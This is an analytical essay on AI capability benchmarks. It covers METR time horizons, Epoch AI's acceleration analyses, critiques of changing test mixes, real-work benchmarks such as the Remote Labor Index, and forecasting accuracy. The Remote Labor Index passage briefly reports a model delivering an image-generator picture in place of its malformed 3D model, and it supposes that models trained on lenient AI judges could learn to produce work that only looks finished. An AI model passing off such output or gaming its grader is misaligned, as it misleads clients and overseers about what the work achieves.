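That paper argues that METR's curves can't support this conclusion either. Suppose a model never fails on half of all tasks, and on the other half its success rate halves with every hour of task length. Overall success is 75% on one-hour tasks, 62.5% on two-hour tasks and 56% on three-hour tasks. The risk of failure seems to fall from 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second and 10% in the third. It is actually constant for both kinds of task, but the easy tasks make up more and more of the successes. Researchers can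 distinguish this effect from a real fall in risk by running a model many times on the same tasks.

METR's repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty for AI. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is a fair summary of the whole group but a poor predictor of whether it can do a particular two-hour task.

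## Did AI progress speed up, or did the tests change?

On the broadest measures of AI capability, progress since 2024 has been about twice as fast as before. But researchers replaced many of the tests behind those measures over the same period. The newer tests focus on mathematics and programming, which companies were training their models to do, so the change of tests could explain some or all of the speedup.

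### A bend in spring 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a speedup on the scale they had built from 38 benchmarks. They fitted two straight lines to the record scores, one before and one after a break date, and compared the slopes. The lines fit best with the break in April 2024. The record score rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterward. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below the threshold of 2 they had set for detecting an acceleration.

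Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up. It falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. When they simulated a real doubling of speed with moderate noise, the method detected it within two to three months. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, someone who considered one 50% likely should raise that estimate only to 72% after a detection. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to look for other evidence.

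In these simulations, new benchmarks got steadily harder. The false-alarm rate therefore doesn't show how often the method would fail when many benchmarks of a new kind arrive at once, as they did in 2024.

Epoch AI later found a similar speedup using scores up to December 2025. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen 90% faster since April 2024, and METR's time horizons had grown 40% faster since October 2024. The two results for April are hardly independent, because both analyses use Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores and nearly the same scale. Time horizons come from a separate set of tasks, so they are better corroboration, although their speedup was smaller and came six months later.

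### Eight curves, four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a more thorough test, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* The researchers judged each curve by its errors on later models, because a flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict badly. For the ECI, they fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and predicted scores for the next six months. They then repeated this with one more result added each time, until they reached the end of the data.

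They compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index of results on WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning problems. One curve was a straight line for the whole period, one used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and one was a line that could bend. The other five grew steeper at different rates, and the steepest would reach infinity at a fixed date.

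Progress had clearly sped up on the first three measures, and the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the steepening curves also predicted well, so the data can't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

The result didn't depend on how the researchers chose the data points. In one version, they drew a line between successive record holders and compared daily values, so that more frequent model releases alone couldn't make progress look faster.

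The separate lines had an advantage over the other curves because Epoch AI sorted the models into two groups knowing that reasoning models had turned out to be important, which a forecaster in June 2024 couldn't have known. The measures also overlap, since both the mathematics index and the ECI include FrontierMath and the mock mathematics competition.

WeirdML showed no speedup, and a single straight line predicted its results best. On this test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

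### The rate since then

By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the rate of progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. The estimate uses 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and 10 non-reasoning ones, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. When o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the one for non-reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

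Rates like these have to come from a single version of the index, because each refit can shift old values. Between the data from the end of 2025 and the data from September 1, 2026, GPT-5.2's value rose from 152.0 to 153.3 and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 154.0 to 153.1, which reversed their order. Someone who subtracted an old value from a new one would count such shifts as progress.

The next table uses only the September data. Each rate is calculated from the first and last record holders of a period, which is rougher than fitting a line but easier to follow.

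| Models | Period | Change in the record | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | March 2023 to February 2024 | 126.2 to 126.5 | 0.3 |
| Non-reasoning | February 2024 to February 2025 | 126.5 to 137.6 | 11 |
| Reasoning | September 2024 to August 2025 | 136.6 to 150.0 | 15 |
| Reasoning | August 2025 to June 2026 | 150.0 to 162.5 | 15 |

Reasoning models show no clear sign of a further speedup before the summer of 2026. Fitted lines give rates of 14 and 17 points a year for the two periods, but the later period has only eight records, so the difference could easily be chance.

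The non-reasoning models are more surprising. Their record hardly changed in the year after GPT-4, then rose by 11 points in the next year. The average of 6 points a year doesn't show this change, and reasoning models can't explain it because they aren't in the group.

GPT-4's value is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, and the model may have been unusually advanced for its time. But a longer baseline gives a similar result. In Epoch AI's older data, the record rose by about 4 points a year from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Non-reasoning models gained almost 11 points in the following year.

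Much of the speedup therefore seems to have begun before the first reasoning models, which fits the April 2024 break. Epoch AI acknowledges that "reasoning" is a loose label for several changes made within a few months of one another, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. This training could have improved non-reasoning models too. A fault in the scale could also have made progress seem to speed up at this point for all models.

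A few weeks of data reveal little about the trend. As of September 1, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's June record of 162.5, and the trend line had risen almost 3 points above that record. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166, published two weeks later, was back on the line.

OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* indicates that it and Claude Fable 5.2 topped the ECI that day. The September trend line predicts a score of 168 for that date, with a 90% interval from about 165 to 174. GPT-6.2 Astra's reported score of 174 would therefore be high but just possible even if the trend had not changed.

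GPT-5 is fixed at 150 in every version of the index, so measuring the rate from it avoids mixing versions. If 174 is right, the frontier gained 24 points in just over 15 months, or about 19 points a year. An error of 3 points either way, typical for recent models, would put the rate anywhere from 16 to 21. That suggests faster progress than 14 points a year, but the estimate depends on one model, and record scores tend to be high partly by chance.

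### Sharper tests

Critics argue that the bend in 2024 could instead come from a change in the measuring scale. In the fit behind the ECI, benchmarks released from 2024 on are about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. If the fit doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress will seem to speed up once newer tests supply most of the scores.

The fit estimates each test's slope and allows for it, so steeper tests don't cause a false acceleration by themselves. They could if the fit underestimates the slopes of the newer tests, which is plausible because it includes a penalty on extreme values that pulls the slopes closer together. Without the penalty, the newer tests come out about twice as steep as the older ones.

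If the true ratio were 2 and the fit used 1.5, gains measured on the newer tests would be a third too large, and the real rate for reasoning models would be 10.5 points a year instead of 14. That is still well above 6. The newer tests would have to be more than twice as steep as the fit assumes to explain the whole difference. But this calculation assumes that every test has a curve of the same shape, which is the assumption critics trust least.

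They point to the mathematics index as a possible sign of the same problem. Its one test from before 2024, a set of hard competition problems, is 30% to 40% less steep than the later ones. This difference is smaller than in the ECI as a whole, and the bend in the mathematics index also looks smaller. With only a handful of tests, this could be a coincidence.

Critics make a similar argument about time horizons. METR's shortest tasks take a single step, while the longer ones require many steps to go right, so small improvements in a model affect its results on them more. Progress on METR's tasks seems to speed up at about the time models master the short ones. The ECI and the time horizon could therefore share a flaw, which would make their agreement weak evidence that AI progress sped up.

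The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2023, far beyond the 30-second limit of the single-step tasks. In Fithian's reanalysis, going from 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes was also much easier than the steps that followed. If ability had grown at a constant rate, horizons should have grown quickly up to o1 and more slowly afterward.

Time horizons doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours. Even if that model's horizon was only 5 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, the doubling time was under five months. This is fairly strong evidence that progress on software tasks accelerated, though it comes from only three models.

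### Different skills

Changing the tests may also have gradually shifted what the scale measures towards mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, the skills that companies were training.

Changing the mix of tests in an index can make progress appear to speed up. Suppose models improve by 15 points a year in mathematics and code and by 5 points a year in everything else. An index that weights the two groups equally will rise by 10 points a year. If its makers then add tests until mathematics and code have 80% of the weight, it will rise by 13 points a year, even though models aren't improving faster at anything.

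This effect could account for part of the jump from 6 points a year to 14, but probably not all of it. For it to explain the whole jump, some skills would have to have been improving by at least 14 points a year all along, and the index would have to have shifted from barely measuring them to measuring little else. The effect also can't easily explain why the mathematics index sped up, since all of that index's tests are in one field.

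Both sides can explain the lack of a speedup on WeirdML. Critics would expect none because it is a single test that didn't change when the others did. Epoch AI would expect none if reinforcement learning mainly improved skills that companies trained for. Epoch AI also agrees with the critics that the speedup may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Those two fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically.

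### How the choice of tests changes the result

Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering show how much a single comparison can depend on the mix of skills tested. A model that scores 160 on the mathematics index does as well on mathematics tests as would be expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

GPT-6 Astra led the general index in September. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists it as the leader in mathematics but not in software engineering, where it was 3 points behind Claude Fable 5.1, or about 11 weeks of progress at the current rate. Someone who looks only at programming would therefore see slower recent progress at OpenAI.

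The separate indexes can't settle whether the speedup was real, though, because they inherit any distortion in the general scale.

Artificial Analysis changed its index twice within about a week of GPT-6 Astra's release. The scores in the table are from *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber.

| Version of the index | Main changes | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
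|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | | 61 | 66 |
| 4.2 | Added two tests of work with documents and files, removed GPQA Diamond | 55 | 57 |
| 4.3 | Added Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a test of business workflows | 53 | 53 |

GPT-6 Astra went from 5 points behind to level, though neither model changed. The revisions were reasonable. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, and gave more weight to tests with private questions to make the index harder to game. The share of such tests rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 45% in version 4.3.

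GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points more than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.3 of the index. If the index is a simple weighted average, most of that gain came from two tests, based on the weights Artificial Analysis publishes. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10%, the newer model scored 59% and the older one 40% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which adds 1.9 points to the index. On a test of factual knowledge, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for the older model to 51% for the newer one, which adds about 2 points at a weight of 5%.

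Those two results make up about two-thirds of the gain. On GDPval-AA v2, which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations, the newer model did worse than the older one. An index with more weight on professional tasks and less on Terminal-Bench would have shown a smaller improvement.

The index changed again that autumn. GPT-6 Astra scores 57 on a later version, after scoring 61, 55 and 53 on the earlier ones. According to Artificial Analysis, version 5.0.1 drops three of the tests in version 4.3, including GDPval-AA, and adds two.

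The ECI handles new tests much better because it estimates how hard each one is. Refitting moved GPT-5.2's score by 1.3 points, or about five weeks of progress. The risk is that what the index measures will slowly drift, which would be harder to notice than a sudden change.

The choice of models for comparison can have a similar effect. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* discusses Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to make six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. On Epoch AI's scale, outside estimates put the same model on the existing trend. Todd suspects that Anthropic's version includes more programming and agent tasks. But a reader pointed out that both estimates come from Anthropic's data, and that the second only converts that data to Epoch AI's scale.

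If the reader is right, a different mix of tests can't explain the contrast. One chart compares the model with Anthropic's earlier models and the other with models from all companies. Anthropic had been behind. In Epoch AI's September data, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was almost 6 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released a week later in April. A company that catches up will seem to accelerate on its own chart even if the frontier advances steadily, and Todd considers this one of the more likely explanations.

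### Evidence that could settle it

The most direct check would be to run the same pair of models, such as two from 2024, on a set of older benchmarks and a set of newer ones, then estimate the difference in capability from each set. If the newer tests exaggerate progress, the estimated difference will be larger on them. Both models would need to score well away from 0% and 100% on both sets, which rules out most of today's frontier models. Older models with downloadable weights would suit this well because anyone can still run them.

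Researchers could also check when companies trailing the frontier sped up. A fault in the scale should affect every model that passes a certain level, whenever it gets there, while a real change in training methods should appear at many companies at about the same time. Frontier results alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the frontier passes each level only once.

The scores of Mistral, a French company, are weak evidence against a fault in the scale. The frontier reached about 127.5 points in April 2024, around the time of the bend, and Mistral reached that level in July. If the scale exaggerated gains above 127.5, Mistral should also have seemed to speed up from then on. But its best models gained only 8.5 points a year over the next 21 months, down from about 19 a year over the previous ten. The evidence is weak because a new company can make rapid progress at first by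 copying others. The same comparison across many companies would be more convincing.

Neither check would show whether the speedup extends beyond mathematics and programming. That would take tests in other fields that are hard enough not to saturate, with results from several years before and after 2024. Epoch AI says few benchmarks cover such a wide range of models, and it would like to add some from other fields. If scores in those fields kept rising at their old pace, the acceleration could still be real, but it would be limited to mathematics and programming.

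## Do gains on the hardest tests carry over to real work?

A benchmark can be very hard and still have little in common with the work people want AI to do. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of FrontierMath's hardest tier, whose problems can take specialists days. But in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had the same model run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

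Tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for AI. The best evidence comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark of paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* groups the projects by how long a professional needed for them. The models' success rates stay level or rise slightly as the projects get longer, so METR's time horizons, which rely on success falling with task length, don't work for this kind of task. Models still can't transcribe music to a professional standard, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours. Each of the three newest models completed only 15 to 38 of the 240 projects, so success could in fact fall slightly as projects get longer, though probably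 not as steeply as it does on METR's tasks.

Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that models could answer, and GDPx, the test of work in fields such as chip design and finance, was designed to contain tasks that the best models would usually fail. A best score of 12% on GDPx is therefore weak evidence about how much financial or engineering work models can do. Low scores on ordinary work not selected for difficulty would be more worrying for anyone hoping to automate it.

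### Epoch AI's trials on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its own staff do. In its October 2026 trial, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Epoch AI, each model received about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

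The graders used a list of requirements that they would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The best models did well at coding and data analysis but poorly at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style for a graphic design task, but its chart was cluttered, while a staff designer's was clean and simple.

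Hong and colleagues stress that meeting 65% of the rubric doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met mostly the easier requirements, and Epoch AI would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision. Even if all requirements were equally difficult, a model with a 65% chance of meeting each one would meet all of ten independent requirements only 1.3% of the time. As on other all-or-nothing tests, usable work could therefore stay rare for a long time and then become common fairly quickly.

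Epoch AI had already dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping solved tasks keeps a trial difficult but also makes later averages understate progress.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees, even the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a broad index of benchmarks. Other employers may be easier to satisfy, and Epoch AI's research work probably requires more judgment than many office jobs. A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show improvement below the standard.

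### Tests made from paid work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) covers a much wider range of work. Its 240 projects came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Half of them took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. For each project, three human evaluators compare the AI's work with what the professional delivered and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it.

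When the benchmark came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. Anthropic's Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. That raised the record from 6 projects to 38. Early failures were often basic, such as missing files, truncated videos and amateurish drawings. The newer models' work looks much better, but can still fail on closer inspection. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but had made it with an image generator because its 3D model was malformed.

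GDPx scores have also risen. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2, less than a month after the benchmark's launch. Some low scores reflect restrictions on the models more than lack of ability, because safety filters can stop models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. But the filters can't explain the results in finance and law, where Kan and colleagues found that nearly every model scored exactly zero at launch.

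The same team considers GDPval, OpenAI's older test of professional tasks, inadequate for current models. OpenAI released it in September 2025, before AI agents were common. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it used GDPval v2, an internal successor with projects from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on that test, according to IBTimes UK. But progress on this kind of work hasn't been smooth, since GPT-6 Astra did poorly on Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval.

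All these tests leave out much of what employees do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI that improves on the RLI and GDPval to also become more useful in practice. But they argue that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The RLI, for example, excludes any project that involves talking to the client.

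### Learning on the job and solving open problems

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether AI models improve with practice, as new employees usually do, by having a model play a long, campaign-style board game repeatedly. Models play reasonably well from the start, but as of August 2026 they had improved little, if at all, with repetition, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026).

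New models can still be much better than old ones at similar games. In six months, frontier models went from struggling to win the strategy video game Slay the Spire at all to winning over 90% of runs at the lowest difficulty. Benchmarks that test each model once would show this improvement between releases, but not whether a model learns between attempts. An employer would care about both. If a model doesn't learn from corrections, someone has to write down everything a new colleague would pick up in the first few weeks.

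FrontierMath: Open Problems differs because its tasks are both extremely hard and valuable in themselves. They are unsolved research questions, chosen because solving them has a reasonable chance of requiring an idea mathematicians would recognize as new. As on FrontierMath Erdős, a single solution matters more than the percentage solved, because nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is until someone solves it.

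In mathematics, gains on hard tests seem to have carried over to research. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems before its release, and the model later solved two in FrontierMath Erdős. But mathematics is an unusually favorable case, because research problems often resemble harder exam questions, and experts or suitable computer programs can check the proofs.

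Results in AI research have been less encouraging. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. Their best attempts achieved only 15% of the improvement from the human researchers' method, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. But this is a single comparison with a successful method, and most human research projects don't produce one that good either.

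### Are work scores rising more slowly?

The next table compares gains over roughly the same period, except for GDPx, which is too new. The first three tests have answers or programs that a computer can check.

| Benchmark | Period | Rise in best score (%) | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jul 2025 to Jun 2026 | 44.4 to 64.7 | 20 | 0.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Sep 2025 to Jun 2026 | 23 to 80.3 | 57 | 2.6 |
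| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Oct 2025 to Jun 2026 | 13 to 88 | 75 | 3.9 |
| Remote Labor Index | under 8 months, up to Fable 5 | 2.5 to 15.8 | 13 | 2.0 |
| GDPx | Nov 2026 | 12 to 19.3 | 7 | 0.6 |

In percentage points, the RLI has risen more slowly than any of the first three tests. In log-odds, which allow for its very low starting score, it gained more than twice as much as Humanity's Last Exam and somewhat less than SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's corrections account for part of the FrontierMath figure, but it would still be about 3.3 if the early model were scored only on problems without errors.

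The RLI's gain is uncertain because the first record was only six projects. Allowing for chance alone, the true gain in log-odds could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.9. The test conditions also became much more generous. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized its work until the work was good enough or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this critic improved the results. Running one of the original agents under the new conditions would show how much of the rise came from better models.

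Still, the conditions can't easily explain the whole increase. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had the new software and a critic, yet Fable 5 completed about twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. Fable 5's budget was three times as large, but mainly because it costs more per token. Models have become better at freelance work, though it is hard to say by how much.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports scores on work-like tasks that computers can grade, such as laying out a circuit board or calculating legal fees. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9% of the 122 tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* had earlier reported a success rate of about one in four, though possibly on a different set of tasks. Models do much better on Agents' Last Exam than on the RLI, but the choice of tasks may explain more of the gap than automatic grading does. On MBABench 2.0, a test of building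 financial models in spreadsheets, the best pass rate Snorkel AI lists is 15.8%, the same as the RLI record. On SWE-bench CLI, which tests changes to open-source programs, it is 16.6%.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and this broadly holds for tests that resemble real work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 lead both the ECI and GDPx, and GPT-6 Astra was at or near the top of both the ECI and Epoch AI's October trial.

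Scores on two tests can be highly correlated even when models do much better on one than on the other. Suppose five successive models score 50%, 70%, 85%, 93% and 97% on an exam, and 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 8% on a test of office work. The rank correlation is perfect, so the exam scores predict which model is better at office work. They don't show whether any model is good enough to use for it, and the last one still fails 92% of the office tasks.

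Epoch AI offers two main explanations for the correlation. One is that companies work on many fields at once, for instance by buying training data for each, so scores rise together even though the skills are largely unrelated. The other is that models have a general ability, somewhat like IQ in people. Epoch AI suggests that this ability could partly be the length of text over which a model can reason coherently. Both explanations could be partly true.

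If a general ability causes the correlation, models should improve even at jobs for which no company has collected training data. If separate efforts in each field cause it, progress in mathematics is weak evidence that models will improve at those jobs.

There is some evidence for a general ability. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. On MirrorCode, the test of rebuilding whole programs, they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. But both tests involve clear goals and careful reasoning, so they are close to what companies train for. WeirdML's steady trend, perhaps a result of its unusual conditions, fits the other explanation better.

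### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Hong and colleagues expect gains in real work to follow gains on benchmarks after a delay. They think economic effects lag because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes in work that meets 65% of the requirements, but they expect models to reach the required standard on more and more tasks. As an example, they cite a basic chart that Epoch AI no longer needs a person to make.

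The gap is well supported. It appeared in Epoch AI's October trial and in METR's newest tasks, where models did worse when they needed judgment. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reaches a similar view after using the model himself. He considers it almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Failing at one such part can make the whole piece of work unusable.

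The gap between the best scores on SWE-bench Pro and the RLI has grown much more clearly in percentage points than in log-odds. Between autumn 2025 and June 2026, it rose from about 20 percentage points to 64. In log-odds, it rose only from 2.5 to 3.1, well within the uncertainty of the RLI's gain. Percentage points are more useful to an employer, because they measure the share of work that models can finish. But the RLI is still on the flat lower part of the S-shaped curve, so log-odds are better for judging whether open-ended work is falling behind for good.

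The gap may also last because reinforcement learning needs many graded attempts, and AI judges are still poor at grading open-ended work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens each file and inspects it as a client would. Its acceptance rates were about right for the older models used to calibrate it, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. A model trained on such a judge's grades might learn to produce work that only looks finished, like the bathroom picture. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it may be good enough to help train better models.

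A task can be both checkable and open-ended, which makes the dispute harder to settle. In Owen and Bye's experiment, a computer could measure exactly how well each new training method worked, but the agents still had to come up with the idea. The low scores on MBABench and SWE-bench CLI also show that automatically graded tasks can still be hard. On many of these tasks, models seem to lack the ability to decide what is worth doing and to notice when the result is wrong.

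Future RLI scores could help decide between the two views. If log-odds kept rising as fast as they did up to Fable 5, models would complete half of the projects by early 2027. That is probably too optimistic, because part of the earlier gain came from larger budgets and better software. But if newer models tested under the same conditions still completed only about 20% of the projects, while scores on checkable tests of similar difficulty kept rising, that would be strong evidence that work like this is not just following the same curve a little later.

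## Which benchmarks have given the better forecasts?

Past scores on a good benchmark should help people predict later ones. Forecasters have published predictions for AI benchmarks since 2021, and there are now enough results to compare how accurate they were on hard tests, on easier ones and on scales that combine many tests. But the size of the error alone isn't a fair way to compare them. If the best score is already 97%, anyone can predict that next year's will be between 97% and 100%, but that prediction doesn't show how much models will improve.

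### Before and after the steep part

Owen (2024) found language models' scores especially hard to forecast before the steep part of the S-shaped curve begins, according to Ho and colleagues.

Suppose the best model solves 1 of a test's 100 problems, and a year later the best model solves 2. The score has risen by 0.70 in log-odds, and at that yearly rate it would reach 50% six and a half years after the first result. But with so few problems solved, the scores depend heavily on luck. Any of the success rates in the table could easily produce these two scores.

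| True success rate, first year | True success rate, second year | Years from first result to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 6.5 |
| 0.5% | 3% | 2.9 |
| 1.5% | 2% | 14.3 |

A larger test would reduce the effect of luck. It wouldn't help if the problems that models solve first are unusually easy, because we can't infer much about the rest from those.

Near the top of the curve, the ceiling effect and errors in the answer key hide most further improvement. In the middle of the curve, the data show both the score and how fast it is rising.

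### Forecasts and results

The next table lists median forecasts made roughly a year ahead, starting with the tests on which models scored lowest at the time. A positive error means models did better than forecasters expected. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) has difficult programming problems, OSWorld has simple computer tasks, and Cybench has tasks from hacking competitions.

| Benchmark | Record at the time (%) | Forecast (%) | Result (%) | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
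|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, before o3 | 2 | about 10 | 40.7 | about +30 | +1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 7 | 14 | at least 33 | +19 or more | +1.1 or more |
| MATH, for 2022 | 7 | 12.7 | 50.3 | +38 | +1.9 |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24 | about 50 | 40.7 | about −10 | −0.4 |
| OSWorld | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | +13 | +0.6 |
| Cybench | 35 | 62 | 82 | +20 | +1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55 | 88 | 80.9 | −7 | −0.5 |
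| MMLU, for 2023 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 86.4 | +14 | +0.9 |

Measured in log-odds, forecasters' errors were largest on the three tests that started below 10%. Three cases are very few, and a single new model caused much of the error in each: o3 on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 on LiveCodeBench Pro and Minerva on MATH. Still, the pattern fits the S-shaped curve. Forecasts were too low in six of the eight cases, so forecasters usually underestimated progress on easier tests too.

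### MATH and MMLU

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on MATH and MMLU in June of each of the next four years. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected the MATH record to rise from 7% to 12.7% in the first year, but Google's Minerva raised it to 50.3%. They expected a best score of 57.1% on MMLU, and the actual figure was 67.5%. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising* (2022), Steinhardt described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted.

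A year later, MMLU was a bigger surprise than MATH. Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5% when Steinhardt checked it in July 2022, and GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reports that this score was far outside the range Hypermind's forecasters had considered likely, while the MATH result of 69.6% was inside it.

Steinhardt's own forecasts for that year did well on both tests, as did those of another platform, Metaculus. For MATH, he had listed possible sources of improvement, such as better prompting and larger models, and estimated how many points each might add. He later judged that he had identified most of the right sources but had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data. Extending the past trend would have helped him little, because nearly all of the rise so far had come from one model.

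The error on MATH was even larger over four years. Hypermind's forecasters expected 52% by June 2025, but the record was already 94.8% at the start of that year. Barnett (2021) had asked Metaculus users to predict that record in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, and their final estimate was 95%. However, the question stayed open until the day of the result, when the score was already near its ceiling.

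A 2022 tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of predictions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to results that AI later achieved, including results on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension.

| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
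| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad was probably the hardest of the four benchmarks, and its result surprised both groups of forecasters most. But superforecasters gave the MMLU result a slightly lower probability than the MATH result.

Across the 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended past trends. This is weak evidence for using trend lines to forecast AI benchmarks, because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

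### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people predicted scores on five benchmarks in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI trends. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were about as bullish on AI as any group, yet on most of the benchmarks their median forecasts were close to the actual scores or too low.

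The forecasters' overall median for FrontierMath, the hardest of the five tests, was 40%, almost exactly the actual result of 40.7%. This was partly luck, because the median combined two groups whose errors nearly cancelled. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters who answered before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 who answered afterwards. The earlier group's median was about 30 points too low, and o3 had already exceeded it by the end of 2024, as *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes. The later group's median was about 10 points too high.

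On the Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*, 22 forecasters collectively predicted 42.4%, which was also very close to the actual result, although some of them may have updated their estimates late in the year.

Epoch AI's review says a much higher forecast, around 75%, had seemed reasonable because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. It attributes the error to reading too much into o3's result and to a mismatch between these levels and how difficult the problems were for models. But faulty problems may explain much of the error. If models got no credit on the problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed, a score of 40.7% on the whole set would have been about 69% on the rest.

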